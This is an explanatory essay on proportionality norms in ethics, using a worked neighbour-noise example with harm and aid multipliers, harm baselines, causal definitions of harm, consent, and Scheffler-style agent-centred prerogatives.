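# Proportionality norms: when an agent may pursue its own interest at a cost to others

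## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A proportionality norm is a rule that permits an act benefiting the agent only if the cost to others is not too large relative to the agent's gain. The agent is whoever chooses the act, such as a person, a household or a firm. Most people live by such a rule without stating it. Someone who takes a job leaves another applicant without it. A family's garden party keeps the street awake until eleven. The money spent on a holiday would have fed several hungry people if it had gone to a food agency. Few people would call all of these acts wrong. But a driver who races through a village to save two minutes acts wrongly even if he hits nobody, because two minutes is too small a gain to justify the danger. The question is where the line between these cases falls and what moves it.

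Proportionality in punishment is a different matter, since it ties the severity of a penalty to the gravity of an offence. The proportionality that courts look for in state action is also different, because they weigh a public aim, rather than anyone's private advantage, against the rights the action restricts.

### The simplest norm and its extremes

Let *b* stand for the agent's own gain and *c* for the cost to others. Both are amounts on one scale of wellbeing, counted from a baseline, which is the situation that serves as the point of comparison when one asks whether somebody has gained or lost. The simplest norm permits an act if

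*c* ≤ *k* × *b*

where *k*, the multiplier, is some set number. With a multiplier of 5, a gain of 2 can justify a cost of up to 10. The norm gives permission and nothing more, so an agent who may take the gain is also free to leave it.

Several familiar positions correspond to values of *k*. Egoism puts no limit on *k*, so any gain to the agent, however slight, is enough to permit the act. Textbook egoism also makes it a duty to pursue one's own good, but only the missing limit matters here. Impartial weighing sets *k* at 1, so a unit of loss counts as much as a unit of gain, and the act is permitted only if the total does not fall. A ban on any harm sets *k* at 0, so even the smallest loss to anyone rules out the act. Taken literally, this would rule out the job and the garden party as well as the reckless driving, so people who want a zero usually apply it to a narrower class of losses.

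A multiplier of 1 corresponds to consequentialism, the family of views on which the right act is whichever has the best results, impartially considered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, an agent must on this view give up his life if that will save two strangers, and must keep giving to famine relief as long as the recipients gain more than he loses. Strictly, consequentialism requires the best of all the available acts, while the simple norm compares one act with one baseline. Where there are only two options, their demands are the same except in ties. Raising the multiplier makes the norm less demanding. The same entry describes a multiplier of 2 as still very demanding and one of 100 as much less so. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's proposal, a multiplier of up to ten, falls between them.

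### Ana's machine

Ana works at home and can run a noisy machine at night. Running it benefits her by 10 and harms her neighbour, who lies awake, by 30. Suppose for now that she cannot muffle the machine, run it at another hour or pay him for the lost sleep, and that nobody else hears it. The baseline is a night with the machine off.

The cost is three times the gain, so the simple norm permits the act if the multiplier is at least 3. On the same facts, the norm permits the act with a multiplier of 10 and forbids it with a multiplier of 2. Impartial weighing also forbids it, because the act leaves the two of them 20 worse off overall.

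In another version of the case, the noise comes from a jammed pump in the cellar, under the neighbour's bedroom. The pump belongs to neither of them, and Ana never touched it. She could go down and shut it off, but she would lose an evening's work worth 10. If she stays upstairs, she keeps her 10 and he goes without relief worth 30. In both versions, the baseline is the night on which Ana gives up her 10, and the figures are identical. Many people will still judge her more harshly for running the machine than for leaving the pump alone.

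A norm that allows for this judgment needs two multipliers. The aid multiplier, *M*, is the largest benefit to others that an agent may decline to provide for each unit of its own gain. The harm multiplier, *H*, is the largest harm to others that an agent may cause for each unit of its own gain. Ana may leave the pump running if 30 ≤ *M* × 10, and she may run her machine if 30 ≤ *H* × 10. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

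| Norm | *M* | *H* | May she leave the pump on? | May she run her machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | no limit | no limit | yes | yes |
| The same extra weight for both | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Extra weight for failing to help only | 10 | 1 | yes | no |
| Duties not to harm, and no others | no limit | 0 | yes | no |
| Impartial weighing | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Ban on any loss to others | 0 | 0 | no | no |

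The fourth row combines two of the extremes. It is the libertarian view, defended by Jan Narveson, that people have duties not to harm or interfere with one another but never a duty to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that such a view does not require an agent to benefit others even when the agent would lose nothing by it. The last row is stricter than impartial weighing. With an aid multiplier of 0, Ana would have to give up her 10 to spare her neighbour a loss of 1.

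### Harming and failing to help, intending and foreseeing

The justification for the gap between *M* and *H* depends on whether doing harm differs morally from allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the best-known attempt to show that it does not, which James Rachels made in 1975. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith seems no worse than Jones, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

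Warren Quinn replied that the example does not test the distinction, which he took to concern how much it takes to justify an act. On his account, an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. He compared this to privacy, where the police can override a householder's right to keep them out more easily than an ordinary citizen can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. If Quinn is right, the Smith and Jones example does not refute the distinction. His account also fits the use of a multiplier, because a multiplier is a standard of justification. Someone can set *H* far below *M* without holding that Ana is more to blame for an unjustified noise than for an unjustified refusal to go down to the cellar. Consequentialists reject the distinction and use one multiplier for both.

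The distinction between doing and allowing differs from the distinction between moving and keeping still, though the two are easily confused. An actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up, and a donor can let a child starve by phoning to cancel a payment, though philosophers dispute how to classify such cases. If Ana sets a timer in the afternoon that causes noise at night, the noise is her doing even though she is asleep.

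A separate distinction is between harm that an agent intends and harm that the agent merely foresees. The doctrine of double effect rests on this distinction. It holds that an agent may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard example of two bombers. One attacks civilians to break the enemy's will, while the other attacks a military target knowing that as many civilians will die. The doctrine forbids the first attack but may permit the second.

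Under the doctrine of double effect, an agent may sometimes cause a harm that it foresees but does not intend. In traditional formulations, the good effect must be weighty enough to make up for the bad one, so a doctor could not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and justify the death as a side effect. Thomas Aquinas, whom historians credit with introducing the doctrine, wrote that even a well-meant act of self-defence becomes unlawful "if it be out of proportion to the end", as when a man uses more force than he needs.

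Ana foresees her neighbour's bad night, but it does not serve her purpose. She would intend it if she ran the machine to drive him out and buy his flat cheaply. If she left the jammed pump roaring for the same purpose, she would intend a harm that she merely allows. Whether an agent intends a harm is therefore independent of the difference between *M* and *H*, and a norm could set a lower harm multiplier for losses that the agent brings about as a means. Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine set the multiplier to zero for killing the innocent. Secular versions may require only a stronger justification.

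An agent-centred prerogative is a moral permission to give one's own interests more weight than an impartial count would give them. In the pump case, an aid multiplier above 1 represents this permission. A constraint is a moral prohibition, for example on harming, that holds even when breaking it would have somewhat better results overall. A harm multiplier below 1 acts as a constraint. Suppose the machine gained Ana 40 and still caused her neighbour a loss of 30. The total would rise by 10, but an *H* of 0.5 allows her to cause a loss of at most 20, so she would have to leave the machine off.

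Philosophers tend to discuss the two together because a permission to put oneself first would also permit harming others if there were no separate rule about harming. Suppose a person may save his own life rather than those of two strangers. Without such a rule, he may also kill two strangers to save himself, which not even impartial consequentialism allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands takes this to show that prerogatives need to be paired with constraints. In Ana's case, a multiplier of 10 looks modest as a limit on how much she must help, but it would also let her inflict a loss of 100 for a gain of 10, so anyone who chooses a value for *M* still has to choose one for *H*.

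### Why gains and losses need a common scale

All of this assumes that Ana's 10 and her neighbour's 30 are amounts of the same thing. Economists have long doubted whether that makes sense. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's preferences or wellbeing into one verdict), held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". His framework uses only each person's ranking of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that, with only rankings, it is meaningless to claim that one person prefers a change more than another person prefers a different change. On this view, it is meaningless to say that the neighbour loses more than Ana gains.

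We can find out how much information a norm needs by asking which changes to the numbers should make no difference to its verdicts. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys social choice theory by this method, which also applies to the ratio of *c* to *b*. Multiplying everyone's wellbeing by the same positive number only changes the unit. If that number is ten, the gain becomes 10*a* and the loss 30*a*, but the ratio is still 3 and no verdict changes. Adding a constant to anyone's figures also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the constant cancels when we subtract the baseline. But if each person's wellbeing is measured in a private unit, we may multiply or divide the neighbour's figures alone by ten. The ratio is then 30 or 0.3, and no fact makes one more correct than the other. Only the two extreme norms can still be applied, since a ban requires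 knowing only whether anybody loses, and egoism requires no information about other people. Every multiplier in between requires a common unit.

The problem also affects social orderings, which rank outcomes from best to worst for a whole society based on its members' wellbeing or preferences. Blackorby and Bossert report that if comparisons between persons are ruled out, no social ordering can both treat people alike and count it as an improvement when everyone gains. Measuring each person's wellbeing more finely on that person's own scale does not help.

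We can still compare some outcomes if we can rank people's positions against each other but cannot measure the distances between them. Suppose Ana stands at 20 with the machine off and 30 with it on, while her neighbour stands at 90 and 60. Relabel these four levels, from lowest to highest, as 0, 50, 60 and 65. The order is unchanged, but Ana now gains 50 and her neighbour loses 5, so the ratio of gain to loss is meaningless when only the order is known. Ana is still the worse off of the two whether the machine is on or off, which is enough to apply leximin, the ranking that prefers the outcome whose worst-off person fares better and breaks ties by the next worst-off. Leximin prefers the machine on. Had Ana stood at 60 and 70 and her neighbour at 50 and 20, it would have preferred the machine off, although on the original scale the gain is 10 and the loss 30 in both cases. Leximin ranks outcomes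 by people's levels, so it cannot replace a proportionality norm, which depends on how much they gain and lose.

We can sometimes be confident that one person's loss outweighs another's gain without knowing the exact rate of exchange between their wellbeing. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, gives the example of the emperor Nero, whose pleasure in the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of all the other Romans who suffered from the fire. A rough rate can also be enough in Ana's case. If we know only that a unit of the neighbour's wellbeing is worth between half and twice a unit of hers, his loss is between 15 and 60 on her scale, and the ratio of cost to gain is between 1.5 and 6. Whatever the true rate, the machine is forbidden if the multiplier is 1 and permitted if it is 10. The verdict depends on the true rate only if the multiplier is from 1.5 up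 to 6.

Deciding where such a range should come from is harder. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* says welfare economics still has no clear consensus on how to compare wellbeing across persons. Sen recounts that researchers have inferred wellbeing from what people spend, asked about it in questionnaires, or observed people's living conditions. Each method has known faults. Reports of satisfaction, for instance, are unreliable where people have suffered for a long time, because they may come to terms with their deprivation and want less. For example, a neighbour who gave up on quiet nights years ago may put his loss at 5.

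## Deciding which losses to others count

A common scale fixes the size of a unit, but a loss is the difference between two points on the scale, so someone also has to choose a baseline to measure it from. Without a baseline, *c* has no value, and we can't use a multiplier to judge whether the cost is proportionate. Ana's neighbour was at 60 with the machine running, which is a loss of 30 if the baseline is a quiet night at 90. If the baseline were a night at 70, his loss would be 10, and the ratio of cost to gain would be 1 instead of 3.

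There are four main candidates:

- the counterfactual baseline: how the person would have fared if the agent had not acted
- the historical baseline: how the person stood before the act
- the entitlement baseline: what the person had a right to, or could properly expect
- the absence baseline: how the person would fare if the agent did not exist

Three cases help to test the baselines for measuring loss. A grocer opens a shop opposite an older one, gains 10, and takes trade worth 20 from its owner. A dyer gains 10 by emptying his vats into a stream, which leaves the family downstream 20 worse off. A retired bookkeeper has done a neighbour's accounts for free for some years. She stops, which gives her free time worth 10 and leaves him 20 worse off. On the counterfactual baseline, which compares each person's position with what it would have been if the agent had chosen otherwise, the ratio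 of loss to gain is 2 in all three cases. Yet many people would say that only the family downstream has a complaint.

### Losses through competition

John Stuart Mill gives the best-known discussion of cases like the grocer's in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He holds that society may call people to account only for conduct that damages the interests of others, but that such damage does not always justify interference. Whoever succeeds "in an overcrowded profession, or in a competitive examination" profits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment, but Mill thinks the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this kind of suffering. Society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

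Mill grants that the losers have lost something, but he disregards the loss because mankind does better when people pursue their aims undeterred by it. The exemption therefore depends on the general results of competition, and an argument that some form of competition has bad results would count against it.

A norm with a low harm multiplier can hardly work without such an exemption. *Competition Wrongs* (Cornell 2020) quotes the judge and economist Richard Posner on a petrol station that opens opposite another and takes revenue from it. One owner's loss is the other's gain, so total wealth does not fall, whereas it would if the newcomer destroyed his rival's pumps. But if *c* equals *b*, a norm with any harm multiplier below 1 forbids the new station. Cornell also quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that nobody could even begin to lead a life if "bare competition harm"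 were banned.

Dworkin's explanation is that the loser never had a right to win. Cornell doubts that rights settle the matter, and uses a Florida case from the 1970s to show why. A property company called Lehigh paid to bring prospective buyers to see its land. Leroy Azar, a former employee, spotted its customers in the street by their big envelopes of sales literature and persuaded them to cancel their purchases and buy from him. Federal law let those customers cancel within three days, so Lehigh had no right to hold them to their purchases. The court still found that Azar had wrongfully interfered with Lehigh's business, and Cornell agrees that he wronged the company. If that is right, an exemption for all lost trade is too broad, and the exemption has to depend on the means the winner used, as Mill's did.

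Mill also leaves out losses that consist only in disliking what someone else does. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, makes this precise by giving each person two rankings of the possible states of society, one by preference and one by interest. A group may make a change its members prefer as long as nobody outside the group is worse off in terms of interest. If Ana's neighbour sleeps through the noise but disapproves of night work, *c* is 0. But Green's version doesn't exempt competition. The older grocer's income is presumably among her interests, so the new shop would fail the test.

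### Harm as a wrongful setback to interests

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, tied harm in the legal sense to what people do to one another. He held that nature or bad luck can block a person's interests, but only human beings can invade them. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) sets out a later version of Feinberg's account, in which A harms B if A's act or omission is faulty, has no excuse or justification, sets back B's interests, and violates one of B's rights. On this account, the grocer harms nobody, the dyer harms the family if they have a right to clean water, and the bookkeeper harms her neighbour only if she owed him the work.

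We cannot put Feinberg's whole account of harm into a proportionality norm, because we use the norm to decide whether the act is justified. If *c* included only unjustified losses, we would have to know whether the act was justified before we could apply the norm. Perry objects to building fault into harm on the different ground that a broken leg is a harm whoever was to blame for it. The norm can still use Feinberg's idea of a setback to interests and, if we can say beforehand what rights people have, his idea of a violated right.

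Feinberg measured the setback against the counterfactual baseline, and Perry prefers the historical one. In one of Feinberg's examples, a kidnapper keeps a contestant from a beauty pageant in which she would have won a million dollars. She is no poorer than before, so Feinberg concluded that the historical baseline misses the harm. Perry answers that the kidnapping took away something she already had, the option of entering.

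In another example, a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition less than she should have. The patient is better off than before, and presumably than with no treatment. He counts as harmed only by comparison with what the doctor ought to have done, which is in effect the entitlement baseline. Perry meets a similar difficulty when someone prevents a sick man from recovering, because the man was never healthier than he is now. Perry tentatively suggests that the body's natural tendency to heal is something the man had and lost. This saves the historical baseline by treating a future the man could expect as part of his past.

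### Two provisos against gaining at another's expense

John Locke held that a person may take land or goods from the common stock if "enough, and as good" remains for others. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, adapts this proviso and argues that taking an unowned thing gives no lasting title to it if doing so worsens the position of people who can no longer use it. For example, a man may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. He also may not charge what he likes if he owned one of several water holes and all the others have dried up.

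A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may sell it only on his own terms, because other people can still get the chemicals. The bookkeeper is similar, since she withholds only what her neighbour would never have had without her. Nozick exempts the losses that a new competitor causes to a seller, so the grocer does not break the proviso. The dyer breaks it only if filling the stream with dye counts as appropriating the stream. Nozick admits that his baseline is very low compared with what people have in a society with private property, and he expects violations only in catastrophes or on desert islands. If we used this baseline to calculate *c*, most everyday losses would be zero.

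David Gauthier extends the proviso from property to all dealings between people who hope to cooperate. According to Torek's *Liberties, Not Rights* (1994), Gauthier forbids bettering one's own position through dealings that worsen someone else's, unless this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. He measures the other person's loss against a world without the agent, and the agent's gain against a world without the other person.

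Gauthier accepts that, under the second comparison, a man who dumps waste upstream does not break the proviso if he has no other dealings with the people below, because he would be no worse off if they did not exist. Ana would also gain her 10 if nobody lived next door, so the proviso would let her run the machine however much her neighbour suffered. The proviso is of little use for judging such cases because it leaves out nearly every side effect.

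Torek finds a further problem. Suppose a farmer takes the best land, leaving a woman to work poorer soil. On Gauthier's terms, she may take part of his crop, because that only returns her to the position she would have had if he did not exist. By the same reasoning, the older grocer could take goods worth 20 from her rival's shelves.

The table shows the value of *c* in the three cases.

| Baseline | New grocer | Dyer | Bookkeeper who stops |
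|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Historical | 20 | 20 at first, 0 once the stream is already dirty | 20 against last year, 0 against the time before she began |
| Entitlement | 0 | 20 if the family has a right to clean water | 0 unless she owed him the work |
| Absence | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Only the entitlement baseline separates the dyer from both of the others, but it depends on a prior answer to who has a right to what. It also makes the aid multiplier useless. If Ana's neighbour has no right to her help with the jammed pump, her refusal counts as no loss to him, and the multiplier never applies. A norm with both multipliers therefore needs two baselines. Losses from harm should be measured against what the other person could rightfully expect, and losses from a failure to aid against what the agent could have done. The bookkeeper's neighbour then has a loss of 20 under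 the aid multiplier, and the bookkeeper may stop if *M* is at least 2.

### When the loss would have happened anyway

The counterfactual baseline gives the wrong answer in cases philosophers call pre-emption, where something else would have caused the same loss. Perry imagines a man who sets a fire that burns down a house. A second fire would have reached the house at the same moment if the first had not used up the fuel in its path. The owner is no worse off than he would have been without the first fire, but that fire plainly harmed him.

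The same thing could happen in Ana's building. Suppose the tenant above her has an equally loud machine and runs it whenever hers is off. Her neighbour would then still be at 60 without her noise, so on the counterfactual baseline *c* is 0 and Ana may run her machine for the slightest gain. If she would also run hers whenever the tenant's was off, the tenant has the same excuse. The baseline therefore implies that neither of them causes the neighbour any loss, even though he never sleeps.

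Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, handle pre-emption with a causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others. Let *A* be 1 if Ana's machine is on and 0 if it is off, and let *T* do the same for the tenant's. The tenant's habit gives the equation *T* = 1 − *A*, and there is noise if either variable is 1. On the actual night, *A* is 1 and *T* is 0. In the plain counterfactual test, we change *A* to 0 and recalculate *T*, which becomes 1, so the noise continues. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that also lets us hold other variables at their actual values. If we hold *T* at 0 and change *A* to 0, the noise stops, so Ana's machine caused it.

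Their definition of harm adds a default utility, *d*, which is the level of wellbeing that serves as the baseline. An act harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The actual outcome is worse for the person than *d*.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If *d* is 90, Ana harms her neighbour, because he is at 60 and her machine caused the noise. Strict harm has a third condition, that the alternative would not in fact have turned out worse. If the tenant's machine is louder and would have left the neighbour at 50, Ana harms him but does not strictly harm him.

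The default also separates harming from failing to benefit. A man who considers giving a friend his golf clubs but keeps them does not harm the friend, who had no reason to expect them. But if a professional golfer has bought his caddy new clubs before every season, the default may be that the caddy gets them, in which case withholding them harms him. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that not tipping a waiter harms him in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects a tip. The bookkeeper's neighbour may be in the same position as the caddy, even though she promised him nothing.

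Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, *d*, and regard this flexibility as an advantage. Someone writing a norm can use the causal model to determine who caused the loss, but people who disagree about entitlement will still disagree about the value of *d*.

### Measuring the harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into an amount. If an act caused outcome *o* rather than *o′*, and *u* is the person's utility, the harm is

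max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) − *u*(*o*))

If several alternatives meet the causal condition, we take the one that gives the largest figure. The harm is thus the distance from the actual outcome up to the default or the alternative, whichever is lower. Suppose the customary tip on a meal is 20 dollars, but a diner has only 5 dollars and no way to get more. She does not harm the waiter by leaving all 5. If she leaves 1 dollar, the harm is 4 dollars, not 19. The formula omits the condition for strict harm, which Beckers and colleagues set aside for simplicity, so it would assign Ana a harm of 30 even if the tenant's louder machine would have left her neighbour at 50. They note that setting the harm to zero in such cases restores the condition.

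People who agree on all the facts may still calculate different amounts of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Either way, 80 patients in 100 survive.

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, in this case no treatment. They find that the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10 in 100, who would have lived without it. Beckers and colleagues take a cure as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. Assuming that the effects of the options are independent, they find that the first treatment harms 16 in 100 and the second 20 in 100. They object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody counts as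 harming nobody. The objection applies to any default action, since an agent who takes the default can never cause harm by this measure, whatever the result.

*Quantifying Harm* also allows the default to be an interval instead of a single value. Outcomes below the interval are harms, outcomes above it are benefits, and outcomes within it are neither. If guests at a child's birthday usually bring a present costing 15 to 20 dollars, a cheaper one counts as a harm and a more expensive one as a benefit. In Ana's case, if the interval ran from 75 to 90, noise that left her neighbour at 80 would not count. If it left him at 60, his loss would be 15 rather than 30. An interval is therefore a convenient way to build tolerance for minor nuisances into a norm.

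Where an act affects many people, Beckers and colleagues add up the individual harms and then apply a fairness clause. The modeller lists in advance the groups that should not bear a disproportionate share. If the average harm in a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a margin *β*, the clause adds a fixed penalty *α* to the total. Suppose a policy harms 1,000 people by one unit each in a population of 100,000, an average of 0.01. If all of them belong to a listed group of 2,000, the average in that group is 0.5. With *β* at 0.1 and *α* at 500, the total harm is 1,500. If the same harms were spread evenly across the population, the total would be 1,000. Because the penalty is fixed, a group just over the margin adds as much of a penalty as one that bears nearly all the harm.

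### Ana's case under three baselines

Suppose nobody else would make noise if Ana's machine were off. The previous tenant of her flat ran a loom every night until he left last week, which kept the neighbour at 70. The house rules permit enough noise at night to leave the neighbour at 75. Ana cannot work more quietly, so she is at 20 in every baseline and gains 10 by running the machine.

| Baseline | Neighbour's level in the baseline | *c* | *c* / *b* | Permitted if *H* = 1? | Permitted if *H* = 2? |
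|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: a night without the machine | 90 | 30 | 3 | no | no |
| Entitlement: the most noise the rules permit | 75 | 15 | 1.5 | no | yes |
| Historical: last week, with the loom | 70 | 10 | 1 | yes | yes |

Ana does the same thing in every row, and the neighbour always ends the night at 60. The historical baseline is the most lenient because the loom had already spoiled his nights, so Ana benefits from moving in after a bad tenant. The entitlement baseline avoids this, but it is fair only if the house rules are. If the noisier tenants wrote them, the neighbour can object that 75 is too low. A norm's author should choose the baseline before anyone works out the figures, because an agent who may choose it afterwards will be tempted to pick the one that permits the act.

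### What consent changes

Now suppose Ana tells her neighbour about the machine and he agrees to it. His consent may be evidence about the size of his loss. Mill treats a voluntary choice as evidence that what a person chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. On that view, the neighbour's agreement suggests that 30 was too high an estimate. But his consent may also be a waiver. He may expect to lose the full 30 and give up his complaint about it, so that the loss is real but *c* is 0. If he then sleeps worse than he expected, consent that served only as evidence was misleading and the loss counts again, whereas a waiver stands until he withdraws it or the agreed time runs out.

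Either kind of consent counts for little if the neighbour did not know what he was agreeing to. Mill thought one may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Similarly, a neighbour who agreed to the noise expecting a hum has not accepted a roar. Consent also covers only the people who gave it, so if the neighbour's daughter sleeps in the next room, her lost sleep still counts.

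Mill sets another limit when he discusses a man who sells himself into slavery. If people choose to stay in a situation, we normally presume they can endure it, but the slave can no longer leave. Mill thought that people should in general keep their agreements, so an agreement to accept a month of noise may bind the neighbour. But an agreement to accept noise every night for the rest of his life, with no way out, would be a poor reason for setting *c* to 0.

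Consent explains only some of the losses that Mill exempts. Someone who sits a competitive examination has accepted the risk of failing, but an established grocer never agreed to have a rival open across the street. If the grocer's loss doesn't count, the reason must be either the general benefit of competition or her lack of any right to the customers.

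## Giving one's own gain extra weight

If Ana leaves the jammed pump running, she gains 10 and her neighbour loses 30, so she may do so only if the aid multiplier, *M*, is at least 3. People who find impartial weighing too demanding think *M* should be above 1. But they disagree about how large it should be, whether it should be the same for a headache as for a life, and what could justify any extra weight.

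### Scheffler's formula

The best-known proposal is in Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He lets each agent give his own interests more weight than the interests of others, by a certain proportion. The agent may then produce a suboptimal outcome if, for each better outcome he could have produced, the difference in value does not exceed, "by more than the specified proportion", the sacrifice that the better outcome would have required of him. If every suboptimal option fails this test, he must do what is best.

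Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, called this passage garbled and offered a cleaner version, in which an agent may do what suits him as long as the loss to others is at most *M* times his own gain. *M* is the aid multiplier defined earlier. Scheffler restated the prerogative in much the same way in 1992, comparing the net loss to others with the net loss to the agent. He added that the mathematical precision is artificial and that he had only meant to indicate a rough shape.

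The two versions can give different answers. In the 1982 wording, the inferiority belongs to the whole outcome, and an impartial ranking of whole outcomes counts the agent's gain along with everyone else's. If the ranking simply adds up wellbeing, the shortfall is *c* − *b*. Let *s* be the multiple of the agent's sacrifice that the shortfall may reach. The act is then permissible if

*c* − *b* ≤ *s* × *b*, which is the same as *c* ≤ (*s* + 1) × *b*

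So *M* must always be one more than *s* to set the same limit. Suppose an agent can keep 10 for himself or provide 105 for others. The shortfall is 95. If *s* is 10, the shortfall may be as high as 100, so he may keep the 10. If *M* is 10, the cost to others may be no more than 100, so he may not. A difference of one hardly matters when the multiples are this large, but an author who set *s* at 1, intending impartial weighing, would have set *M* at 2 and given the agent's gain double weight.

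Scheffler's test also compares the act with every better alternative, whereas the simple norm used a single baseline. Suppose Ana could phone the caretaker, which would lose her 1 and spare her neighbour 25 of his 30. With *M* at 10, she may stay upstairs rather than go down to the cellar, because 30 is less than 10 times the 10 she would lose by going. But she may not stay upstairs rather than phone, because 25 is more than 10 times the 1 she would lose by phoning, so she has to phone. Going down herself would not be a better outcome than phoning, because she would lose another 9 and spare him only 5 more.

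Only the agent's own costs, and perhaps those of people close to him, get the extra weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands describes someone who may save himself rather than two strangers. A bystander who could save either him or the two strangers must save the strangers. The weight may also depend on who needs the help. For example, an agent might be permitted to prefer one unit of benefit for himself to ten for a stranger. If his duty to his child is five times as strong as his duty to a stranger, he may prefer that one unit to at most two for his child.

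Promises may remove the extra weight. Scheffler suggests that someone who voluntarily takes on an obligation ordinarily gives up the right to favour himself over the person he owes it to. He may then neglect the obligation for the general good, but not merely for his own. If the bookkeeper had promised to do her neighbour's accounts for another year, even a high multiplier on her own gain would not release her from the promise.

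### Reasons that require and factors that only permit

The multiplier determines whether an agent may favor its own gain, but it does not explain what competes with the duty to help. A choice between a gain of 9 for oneself and a gain of 10 for another person shows how the main explanations differ. Most people would say the agent may choose either.

Derek Parfit weighed requiring reasons, which tend to make an act obligatory, against each other. The agent has an impartial reason to produce the most good and a personal reason to pursue his own. If one is stronger, he must act on it, and if neither is, he may choose. Suppose he can take 9 units of good for himself or give 10 to someone else, and his reason to pursue a unit of his own good is ten times as strong as his impartial reason to produce a unit. Giving the 10 is slightly better impartially, but his personal reason strongly favours the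 9, so he must take the 9, and it would be wrong to give the other person the 10. Kagan raised the same difficulty against Thomas Nagel, who had argued that personal reasons often outweigh impartial ones. If they do, it is hard to explain how anyone could be free to make the sacrifice.

A precise requiring weight has another awkward result. Suppose the agent must choose between 1 for himself and some larger amount for others, and the weight is still ten. He must keep the 1 if others would get 9 and give it up if they would get 11, so he has a choice only if they would get exactly 10. But if he may choose when the amount is 10, surely he may also choose when it is 9.

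Parfit's solution was to deny that the two reasons have precise weights. Within a band of ratios, say from 5 to 20, neither reason is stronger and the agent may act on either. Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert ask whether these permissions would really vanish if the truth about reasons turned out to be precise. The band would also have to be much wider to cover the 9 and the 10, whose ratio of about 1.1 lies well below 5. But widening it without limit would eliminate the duty to help. David Heyd held that the two kinds of reason cannot be compared in strength. Kagan replied that nobody could then ever be obliged to help, even when the burden of helping was negligible.

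Other philosophers keep requiring reasons but weigh them in two stages. In a version that Douglas Portmore defended in 2003, the agent's reason to pursue his own good is not a moral one. His moral reasons alone favour giving the 10, but all his reasons together favour taking the 9, and morality permits him to do either. On Elizabeth Harman's view, he ought, all things considered, to give the 10, and taking the 9 is a mistake that morality allows because of what he would give up by giving. Both views leave the agent morally free to choose, but each implies that one of the two acts goes against the balance of reasons. Many would deny that either the generous choice or the self-interested one is irrational.

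Portmore later tried to answer this objection by first judging whole sequences of acts, up to a lifetime, and then the acts in them. A person may volunteer at a food bank today and relax tomorrow, or do the reverse. Both sequences strike a reasonable balance, so either act is rational today. But someone who dies to save two strangers has no later days to restore the balance, and Portmore accepts that the sacrifice is irrational. He also considers a life of continuous giving irrational, even though nearly every gift in it would be rational on its own.

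Hurka and Shubert treat the competing factor as purely permissive. It has a weight, like a duty, but it can only make an act permissible. If the permission to pursue one unit of one's own good outweighs the duty to provide ten units for others, it also outweighs the duty to provide any smaller amount. The agent therefore has a choice at every ratio up to 10, even if 10 is an exact cut-off. He may also give the other person the ten units, because a permission never obliges him to use it. The inequality *c* ≤ *M* × *b* describes this structure.

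The drawback is that the agent has no special reason to look after himself. If he carelessly throws away a benefit of his own, his only mistake is failing to promote the good impartially, the same mistake he would make by wasting a stranger's benefit. Many people think such a person is imprudent rather than immoral.

The structures also differ over a generous choice that lowers the total, such as giving up 10 so that another person can have 9. Common opinion also permits this. For Parfit, both the personal and the impartial reason favour keeping the 10, so the gift is wrong. A two-stage view can permit it if moral reasons concern only other people's good, which is contentious. To allow the gift, a permissive view must add a permission to count one's own good for less. If an agent may prefer one unit for a stranger to as many as two for himself, he may give up as much as 18 to provide 9.

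| Structure | May the agent take 9 rather than give 10? | May he give 10 rather than take 9? | May he give 9 rather than take 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring reasons, own good weighted exactly 10 | yes | no | no |
| Requiring reasons, weight anywhere from 5 to 20 | yes | no | no |
| Two stages, Portmore (2003) | yes | morally yes, but against the balance of reasons | morally yes, if moral reasons concern only others |
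| Two stages, Harman | morally yes, but a mistake | yes | morally yes, if moral reasons concern only others |
| Permissive factor of 10 | yes | yes | only with the additional permission |

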